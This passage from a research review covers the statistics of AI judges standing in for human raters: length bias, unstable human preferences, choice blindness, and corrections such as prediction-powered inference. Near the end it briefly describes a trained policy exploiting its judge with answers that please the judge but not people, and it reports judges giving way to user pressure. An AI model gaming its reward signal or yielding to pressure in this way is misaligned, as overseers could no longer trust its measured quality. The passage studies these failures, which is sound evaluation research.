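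Maia Polo and colleagues contrast this with a 2024 paper by Dubois and colleagues on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge ranks chatbots. Dubois and colleagues found that adjusting the judge's verdicts for length brought its rankings closer to people's. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that the findings conflict because one compares whole chatbots and the other compares single answers. That explains part of the conflict, but *PRIMEAPE* also compares choices between individual answers, so other differences must matter too.

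One such difference is whether the extra text in longer answers is useful or filler. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tests the two cases separately by padding some answers with filler and cutting useful material from others. All five of its judges could recognize the more complete answer when the extra text was useful. When it was filler, Claude slightly preferred the shorter version. A judge could therefore appear to prefer longer answers in a dataset where the extra text adds information, and shorter ones in a dataset where it is padding.

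Studies also differ in what they hold constant. Maia Polo and colleagues estimated the effect of length alongside dozens of other features, and found that judges on Chatbot Arena favored bold text more than people did. Because long answers often contain more formatting, a study that counts how often a judge picks the longer answer, without controlling for formatting, will mistake some of the judge's preference for formatting for a preference for length.

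Random error can push the results in either direction. When a study compares how often two raters choose the longer answer, the less consistent rater looks less biased, because random choices pull the rate toward one half. If people in *MTalk-Bench* had the same 17.3% bias as the judges but reversed 13% of their choices at random, their measured bias would be about 12.9%. Consistent with this, the average gap in *PRIMEAPE* grew from 4.7 to 6.5 points when the researchers left out the three least valid judges.

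In the model that Maia Polo and colleagues use, errors by the judge can have the opposite effect. Suppose people score an answer as its quality plus half its length, where the two are independent. The judge uses the same formula but adds a random error that varies as much as quality does. The best estimate of people's score is then half the judge's score plus a quarter of the length. Length improves the estimate because it is known exactly, while the judge's score includes random error. Fitting the model would give a γ of −0.5, as if the judge undervalued length, even though it values length exactly as people do. Real judges often disagree with people for reasons that no list of features captures, so this probably accounts for some of the negative estimates.

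The judge's instructions matter less than one might expect. Maia Polo and colleagues gave some judges on Chatbot Arena a prompt that asked for concise answers. The prompt for the GPT models didn't mention concision, but those models showed the same pattern. When Hou and colleagues added a warning against length bias to their prompt, at least 97% of the verdicts stayed the same.

Hou and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the data matters. They applied one method and the same four judges to both of their datasets. On SciArena, most of the judges favored longer answers, but people showed no clear preference. On ResearchQA, making an answer one standard deviation longer raised its chance of winning by 21 percentage points with people and by 6 to 11 with three of the judges. The ResearchQA result comes from 169 comparisons between the same two models, so people may have preferred the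 wordier model for reasons other than length. Still, a researcher cannot assume that a judge favors longer answers more than people do.

### People who defend the answer they rejected

So far, people's choices have served as the standard for judges. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how firmly people hold those choices. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. After half of the choices, the next page showed the chosen answer alone and asked the participant to justify it. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead, under the words "You selected this response as the better one."

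In 91% of the 200 swaps, the participant did not point out the change, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four. One participant had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The answer swapped in for it claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiment, published in 2005, people chose between photographs of faces and missed 87% of the swaps.

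The 91% figure probably overstates how many swaps went unnoticed. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant wrote that the answer shown was not the one they had picked. Some participants said nothing but gave reasons that fitted their original choice, and 40% showed some awareness of the swaps, some of them only in a later questionnaire. The pairs were also difficult, with participants agreeing with the dataset's labels only 56% of the time. People might notice swaps more easily when one answer is clearly better.

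The experiment is better evidence about people's explanations than about their labels. Participants gave fluent reasons for choices they had not made, so when researchers check recovered criteria against raters' written reasons, those reasons may describe the answer on the screen rather than what led to the choice. The experiment does not show that 91% of labels are wrong, or even that participants would choose differently if asked again, because real labeling does not involve swaps and raters normally record their choice before anyone asks for a reason.

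Wu also tested fifteen judges by calmly telling each one that it had chosen the answer it had rejected. Nine accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. But unlike the human participants, the judges could reread their earlier verdicts. When Wu had DeepSeek-R1 give its first verdict without reasons, the rate at which it accepted the false claim rose from 1.5% to 52%. Six models still rejected nearly all false claims under these conditions.

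Open pressure changed judges' verdicts much more often than the false claim did. When a user said the other answer was much better and the judge should reconsider, the median judge switched to that answer 91% of the time. This would be a serious weakness in a judge that discusses its verdicts with users, but it matters less in most preference-learning experiments, where the judge gives each verdict separately and nobody argues with it.

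To see how unstable labels might affect training, Wu trained reward models on the dataset after reversing some of its labels. Reversing 10% of them lowered accuracy on untouched test pairs by less than one point. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive. It halved when 16% of labels were reversed for a small model and 33% for a larger one. With half the labels reversed, the data contained no information about preferences, but the reward model still tended to score longer answers higher.

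Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs did far more damage than reversing those on the clearest 30%. Wu considers this worrying because people are probably least sure about close pairs. But ordinary indecision should do less harm, because someone who is unsure will still pick the better answer about half the time, whereas Wu reversed every label in the group and so taught the model the opposite preference.

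### Ratings without a settled preference

A more direct way to test stability is to compare one person's ratings of the same material. Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for such ratings. In PRISM, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges where the same person had rated both on a 100-point scale. The two scores differed by 15 points or more in 20% of the pairs. PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, contained three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words. When the same person rated both versions, the scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave the maximum score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and zero to a reworded version.

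Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 cases in which the same person scored two identical exchanges at least 15 points apart. In 57% of these, they judged that the content gave people no basis for a stable preference, as with the reply to "Hello" mentioned earlier. In another 32%, the rater seemed to have formed a preference while rating. For example, one person gave a neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scores of 87 and 54, and may have found it balanced one time and evasive the other. These cases were selected for being inconsistent, so the percentages don't measure what share of all ratings reflects no preference.

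In PluriHarms, inconsistency did not average out across raters. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the others, and excluding highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the results toward tolerance. But part of this pattern may come from the scale. A person who scores almost every request near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so high scores could make raters appear more consistent.

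Better statistical models could account for some of this, for instance by estimating each rater's error rate. A good model would give little weight in training to answers that reflect no preference, but Ghafouri and colleagues object that it would still treat those answers as noisy measurements of a preference.

### What agreement with unstable labels can show

If people's choices are unstable, a high agreement rate is weaker evidence for a judge than it appears. Suppose people choose answer A 70% of the time on every pair. Two people choosing independently will agree 58% of the time, because 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A judge that always picks A will agree with a person 70% of the time. Judges can therefore agree with people more than people agree with one another by consistently picking the answer most people prefer. AlpacaFarm's best GPT-4 prompt, which predicted the crowdworkers' majority slightly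 better than another crowdworker did, may have had this advantage.

A judge can also score well by copying habits that have nothing to do with what people care about. Suppose people have settled preferences on 40% of pairs and no preference on the rest, where they pick the longer answer 70% of the time. One judge matches every settled preference and guesses at random on the other pairs, so it agrees with people on 70% of all pairs. A second judge gets a fifth of the settled preferences wrong but always picks the longer answer on the other pairs, so it agrees on 74%.

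| Judge | Agreement where preferences are settled | Agreement elsewhere | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows people's preferences | 100% | 50% | 70% |
| Follows length when people have no preference | 80% | 70% | 74% |

The second judge has the higher agreement rate, although its choices reflect less of what people want. Which judge is the better stand-in depends on the question. Human labels favor longer answers, so a judge with the same tendency could be better for predicting what a policy would learn from those labels. The first judge is better for finding out what people value. A single agreement rate doesn't show which judge suits which purpose. A low rate also doesn't show that a judge is bad when people's own choices are nearly random, as they were in the story experiment.

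It would help if the same people repeated some comparisons after a delay, with the answers in the opposite order and the instructions slightly reworded. Researchers could then report the judge's agreement with people separately for the pairs on which people's choices stayed the same. This would not catch every problem, because raters can be consistent while interpreting the instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may understand "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive.

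### When people really do differ

Disagreement can come from unstable preferences or from stable preferences that differ between people. If 60% of the choices on a pair favor A, each person may be choosing A 60% of the time, or 60% of people may always choose A. With one choice per person, the two cases look the same. If everyone chose again, people would repeat their first choice 52% of the time in the first case and always in the second. Averaging is a reasonable way to reduce error in the first case, but in the second it discards the views of 40% of people.

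The seven readers in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* agreed with one another on only 54% of judgments, and the researchers argue that their tastes differed. They note that for six of the readers, the overall choice closely matched the choice on at least one of the five qualities, which random answers would not produce. This is not decisive, because a reader who liked a story may have favored it on those qualities for that reason. The difference between readers is stronger evidence. One chose the reasoning model's story in 37% of the 60 pairs and another in 80%, a gap much too large to be likely by chance if all seven had the same taste.

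The judge's verdicts contained almost none of this variation, so a reward model trained on them would learn a strong preference where readers were divided. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60-40 split between two answers corresponds to a score gap of about 0.4, but if a judge picks the same answer every time, a larger gap always fits its labels better. Dubois and colleagues tried to restore some variety with AlpacaFarm's thirteen simulated raters, but they did not model them on particular people.

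He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, tried to simulate real individuals. They collected 4,200 judgments from 32 trained raters, who chose between two answers or marked them as equal. Afterward, the raters watched a replay of their session and explained their thinking aloud. The researchers then gave a language model one to eight of a rater's judgments and had it predict that rater's other judgments. In some versions, the model also received the rater's spoken reasons or a log of their clicks.

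With three options, random guessing is right 33% of the time. Judges with no information about the rater were right 45% of the time on harmlessness and 50% on helpfulness. The best overall setup, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and the spoken reasons, reached 58% and 56%, which was 9.9 and 5.8 points higher than the same model without examples. Averaged over all setups, accuracy was 3 to 4 points higher with examples from the right person than with examples from someone else, so the models learned something about the individual.

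Adding the spoken reasons improved accuracy by about 2 to 4 points over past judgments alone, while adding the click logs usually reduced it. These results suggest that the reasons people give for their real choices help predict what they will choose next, even though choice blindness shows that people can invent reasons for a choice they never made.

But the simulations captured little individual taste. Averaged over all setups, they did no better, within the margin of error, than always predicting each person's most frequent label. When a rater had disagreed with the majority, the simulations predicted the rater's actual label about 36 to 37% of the time. He and colleagues compare this with always predicting the majority's label, which by definition is never right in these cases, but random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

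The hardest people to simulate were those who often disagreed with the majority and, on helpfulness, those who often marked the answers as equal. Simulation is therefore least reliable for the people whose views a single judge is most likely to miss. The raters did not judge the same pairs twice, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error comes from the simulation and how much from the raters' own inconsistency.

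## Correcting a judge with a small sample of human labels

A researcher can have the judge compare every pair of answers and have people label a small random sample of the same pairs. Some researchers use the human labels only to decide whether the judge is good enough, while others use them to correct the result.

### Could the judge replace one of the raters?

There is no obvious agreement rate that a judge should have to reach, because people also disagree with one another. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) therefore compares the judge with each human rater in turn. It recommends at least three raters and 50 to 100 items.

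To compare the judge with one rater, they leave that rater out. For each item, they count how many of the remaining raters agree with the judge and how many agree with the omitted rater. Whichever of the two has more agreement wins the item, and a tie counts as a win for both. Suppose raters 1 and 2 and the judge prefer answer A, while rater 3 prefers B. With rater 3 left out, both remaining raters agree with the judge, so the judge wins. With rater 1 left out, the judge and rater 1 each agree with one of the two remaining raters, so they tie.

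The judge beats a rater if the share of items it wins or ties is significantly higher than the rater's share minus ε, an allowance for the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The judge passes if it beats at least half the raters after a correction for multiple tests.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, the only dataset in which people compared chatbot conversations. With a plain prompt, no model beat any of the three experts there, although GPT-4o matched the majority on 68% of items. Each comparison had only about two raters on average, so leaving one out usually left a single person to match, which may partly explain the failure.

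Whether a judge passes depends heavily on ε. Nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and almost none did when it was below 0.05. A judge can also pass by repeating the most common answer. When experts rated the factual consistency of summaries, they gave the top mark 89% of the time, and the small model Mistral 7B passed because it also gave mostly top marks. A judge like that would be nearly useless for training. The judge that would do best on this test always gives the majority's answer, although such consistency was a drawback in AlpacaFarm.

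Calderon and colleagues write that researchers can rely on a judge that has passed the test. I would be more careful. The test shows that the judge can reasonably substitute for one more rater, but the judge's remaining errors may still bias a study's result.

In an example from *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), six language models scored 860 real student essays on four topics. Their average score agreed well with trained human raters, with a weighted kappa (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance) of 0.66. A standard test on the models' scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the same test on the human scores did not (p = 0.47). The models had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated those on another by 0.06.

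Higher agreement does not necessarily make such errors less likely. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.8 and 0.9, a range researchers usually call almost perfect. This is probably because a judge with little random error makes even a small bias statistically significant.

### Subtracting the judge's error

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the human labels to estimate the judge's bias and correct for it. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often people prefer a trained policy to the starting one. The judge compares 2,200 pairs of answers, and people label 200 of them, chosen at random. On those 200 pairs, the judge picks the trained policy 61% of the time and people pick it 54% of the time, so the judge overrates the trained policy by 7 points. On the other 2,000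 pairs, the judge picks it 62% of the time. The corrected estimate is 62% − 7% = 55%.

The same estimate equals 54% + (62% − 61%). The 54% comes from the human labels, and the difference between the judge's two figures adjusts for chance in which 200 pairs people saw.

For verdicts like these, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that the correction is unbiased and derives its variance, which is

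p(1 − p)/n + v/m

Here p is the judge's win rate for the trained policy, n is the number of pairs that only the judge labeled, m is the number of human labels, and v is the variance of the difference between the judge's verdict and the person's. With thousands of judge labels, the first term is tiny, so precision depends mostly on v.

If the judge and people agree on 85% of the shared pairs, v is about 0.15 and the correction is more precise than the human labels alone. If they agree on only 70%, v is about 0.30 and the correction is less precise than ignoring the judge. A refinement called PPI++ fixes this by giving the judge's adjustment a weight λ between 0 and 1:

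estimate = 54% + λ · (62% − 61%)

The method uses the data to estimate the best value of λ, the weight on the judge's labels. A poor judge gets a weight near zero, so in large samples the resulting estimate is never less precise than one based on the human labels alone.

| 95% margin of error | Judge agrees with people on 85% of pairs | Judge agrees on 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 human labels alone | ±6.9 points | ±6.9 points |
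| Plain subtraction | ±5.7 | ±7.8 |
| Subtraction with the best weight | ±5.1 | ±6.4 |

The judge's labels alone would give a narrow interval of 62% ± 2.1 points, which would exclude the corrected estimate. In Arawjo's essay example, the corrected test found no significant difference between topics (p = 0.31). When Arawjo redrew the sample of human-scored essays 300 times, the corrected test found a significant difference 5% of the time, which is the error rate expected of such a test.

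### How many human labels is a judge worth?

With the best weight, m human labels are as informative as a larger number of human labels without a judge:

effective number of labels = m / (1 − ρ² · (1 − m/N))

Arawjo's simulations support a rule of thumb that a judge is worth using when ρ², the squared correlation between its verdicts and people's, is at least about 0.4. At 0.4, adding the judge's scores is like having roughly 1.5 times as many human labels. Below about 0.2, the gain is too small to justify the effort. The absolute gain can be modest even for a decent judge. With a ρ² of 0.4, 30 human labels and 300 judge scores are as informative as about 47 human labels.

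Arawjo's package, evalstats, doesn't report corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels. The paper recommends at least 30 for each condition and warns against adjusting the judge's prompt using the same labels used to correct the judge. The judge would then match the human labels unusually well on those items, so the correction would underestimate its errors on other items.

These thresholds are hard to meet with preference labels. If the judge and people each pick the first answer half the time and agree on a share a of pairs, then ρ = 2a − 1. A ρ² of 0.4 therefore requires about 82% agreement, and 0.2 requires about 72%. Many of the judges described so far agree with people on only 65 to 75% of pairs. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched 68% of human preferences in a large dataset from LMArena. That would mean a ρ² of about 0.13, so even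 unlimited verdicts from GPT-5.2 would increase the effective number of human labels by only about 16%.

Much of this shortfall may arise because people choose inconsistently, which limits how often any judge can match them. Even a judge that captures people's preferences very well may therefore do little to reduce the number of human labels needed for a precise estimate.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses the same relationship to plan a study. If a researcher would need n* human labels without a judge, and the judge can rate N items, the number of human labels needed is

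n = N(1 − ρ²) / (N/n* − ρ²)

Suppose n* is 200 and ρ² is 0.7. The researcher needs about 92 human labels with 400 judge ratings, and about 65 with 2,000. More judge ratings cannot reduce the number of human labels needed below n*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here. If ρ² were 0.13, the minimum would be 174.

The researcher has to guess ρ² in advance, usually from a pilot study. If the pilot overestimates ρ², the main study will have too few human labels, so Kim advises planning with a deliberately low value.

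### Which comparisons should people label?

The simple correction needs a random sample. The judge will probably make more errors on pairs where it seems unsure, so if people label only those pairs, subtracting their average error will distort the result.

Researchers can still send people more of the difficult pairs if they know each pair's chance of selection and weight the labels accordingly. Kim considers 1,000 items, of which the judge predicts half well (ρ² = 0.8) and half poorly (ρ² = 0.3). To match 200 human labels, the cheapest design has people label 33 items from the first half and 61 from the second. Each item in the first half has a 6.5% chance of selection, so its correction gets a weight of about 15, compared with about 8 for an item in the second half.

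This design needs 94 human labels, slightly fewer than the roughly 101 needed under equal sampling. Kim finds that the reduction reaches 13% when the judge is very good on one kind of item and very poor on the other, but barely exceeds 2% when the difference is moderate.

Sites that rank chatbots by people's votes often use earlier votes to choose the next comparison, for instance by pairing models that are close in the ranking. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends the correction to this case, again by weighting each vote by the inverse of its chance of selection. Without these weights, the pairs a site compares most often have too much influence, and if people's choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, the final ranking can depend on how the site picked the pairs, no matter how many votes it collects.

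The better the judge, the less random selection the method needs, so a site can favor cheaper comparisons. In simulations, this cut costs by up to 53% without losing precision. But Sargent and colleagues prove that the method always needs some random selection unless the judge is perfect. If a site stops comparing certain pairs, it can't find out whether the judge is wrong about them.

### Errors that change what a policy learns

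If a judge overstates a win rate by 7 points, the researcher can correct the estimate by subtracting 7 points. The same fix would not help in training, because subtracting a constant from the reward would not change the best policy. The researcher instead needs to know which features of an answer the judge overrates.

*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge's errors distort the learned reward when they correlate with the features the reward depends on. Suppose the reward depends on how detailed an answer is, and the judge picks the more detailed answer 10 percentage points more often than people do on casual questions and 10 points less often on technical ones. If half the pairs are technical, these errors cancel and the reward model gives detail about the right weight. If the same judge labels a set in which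 80% of pairs are technical, the average error is 0.2 · 10 − 0.8 · 10 = −6 points, so the reward model undervalues detail.

This is a problem for methods that save labels by choosing informative pairs, because the choice changes the mix. Du and colleagues therefore fit people's reward and the judge's deviations from it together. They then choose the pairs on which the judge's verdicts reveal most about people's reward. With one reward feature and one kind of judge error, the useful information in the judge's verdicts is

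A − C²/D

A is the information the judge's verdicts would provide about people's reward if the judge's bias were known, D is the information they provide about the bias, and C measures how much the two overlap. If the judge is biased about length, and the researcher wants to learn how people value length, the overlap is complete and no information is left after accounting for it. The researcher then can't tell from any number of verdicts whether people like long answers or only the judge does.

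The method chooses pairs for the judge to label, while the human labels come from a separate sample. But the formula suggests that human labels would be most valuable on pairs that differ in a feature where people's taste and the judge's bias are hard to tell apart.

Du and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena data with 17 judges, using 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels. For each learned reward, they measured how much worse the policy it implies would be than the policy implied by a reward fitted to human choices. Accounting for the judge's bias when choosing pairs reduced this gap by 29% compared with an otherwise identical method that chose pairs without considering the bias.

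The practical benefit is less certain. Du and colleagues calculated the loss from the fitted rewards and did not train a language model. The learned rewards predicted 58.3% of new human choices, compared with 58.2% when the pairs were chosen at random. The method also used 8,575 earlier comparisons with human labels to learn how the judges deviate from people, and these don't count toward the 32 to 512. In simulations with few earlier labels, it did worse than the method that ignored the bias.

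### When the correction goes out of date

A correction measured early in training can be wrong later, even if the judge has not changed. Suppose the judge in the win-rate example, which agrees with people on 85% of pairs, picks the trained policy on 93% of the pairs where people prefer it and on 24% of the pairs where they don't. If further training raises the share of pairs on which people prefer the policy from 54% to 70%, the judge will pick it 72% of the time. The judge's error has shrunk from 7 points to 2 because there are fewer pairs on which it can wrongly favor the policy. Subtracting the old 7 points gives 65%, which understates the improvement.

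A different correction avoids this by using the two error rates directly. If J is the judge's win rate for the policy, then

people's win rate = (J − 0.24) / (0.93 − 0.24)

which gives about 70%. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use these two rates to test whether a model's failure rate is below a safety limit. Their method is somewhat less likely than prediction-powered inference to recognize a safe model, but it shows what kind of mistakes the judge makes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also considers cases where the share of good answers changes but the judge's error rates do not.

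Training against a judge can also change the judge's error rates. Suppose the policy has learned to write answers that appeal to the judge but not to people, and the judge now picks the trained policy's answer on 60% of the pairs where people prefer the starting policy's.

| Situation | People's win rate | Judge's win rate | After subtracting 7 points | Using the old error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
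| When people labeled the sample | 54% | 61% | 54% | 54% |
| Policy improves, judge errs as before | 70% | 72% | 65% | 70% |
| Policy exploits the judge | 54% | 78% | 71% | 78% |

In the last row, both corrected estimates show a large improvement that people would not see. Only new human labels on the current policy's answers would reveal the problem.

Landesberg and Narayan found a failure of this kind with real models in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025). They took 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and fitted a correction to one policy's answers, treating GPT-5's scores as the true scores. The correction also worked for three other policies, including a stronger model and one with a different prompt. But it overestimated the average score of a deliberately unhelpful policy by 0.31, even though that policy answered the same Chatbot Arena prompts. Because the true scores came from GPT-5, the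 experiment shows how a correction can fail, but not how often one based on human labels would.

Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking the correction on a small, freshly labeled sample from each new policy. If the average remaining error is clearly different from zero, the researcher should refit the correction or make no claim about that policy's score. However, a small check could miss a sizable error. In the win-rate example, 50 new labels would measure the judge's average error only to within about 11 points. An average can also hide errors that cancel, and *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) finds that a judge can look well calibrated across several subjects combined but be far off within one of them.

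Researchers who train against a judge therefore have to collect human labels throughout training, as Christiano and colleagues did. They also need to base the final estimate on separate labels that played no part in choosing a checkpoint, because the checkpoint with the highest corrected score out of many will tend to be one whose score is too high by chance.
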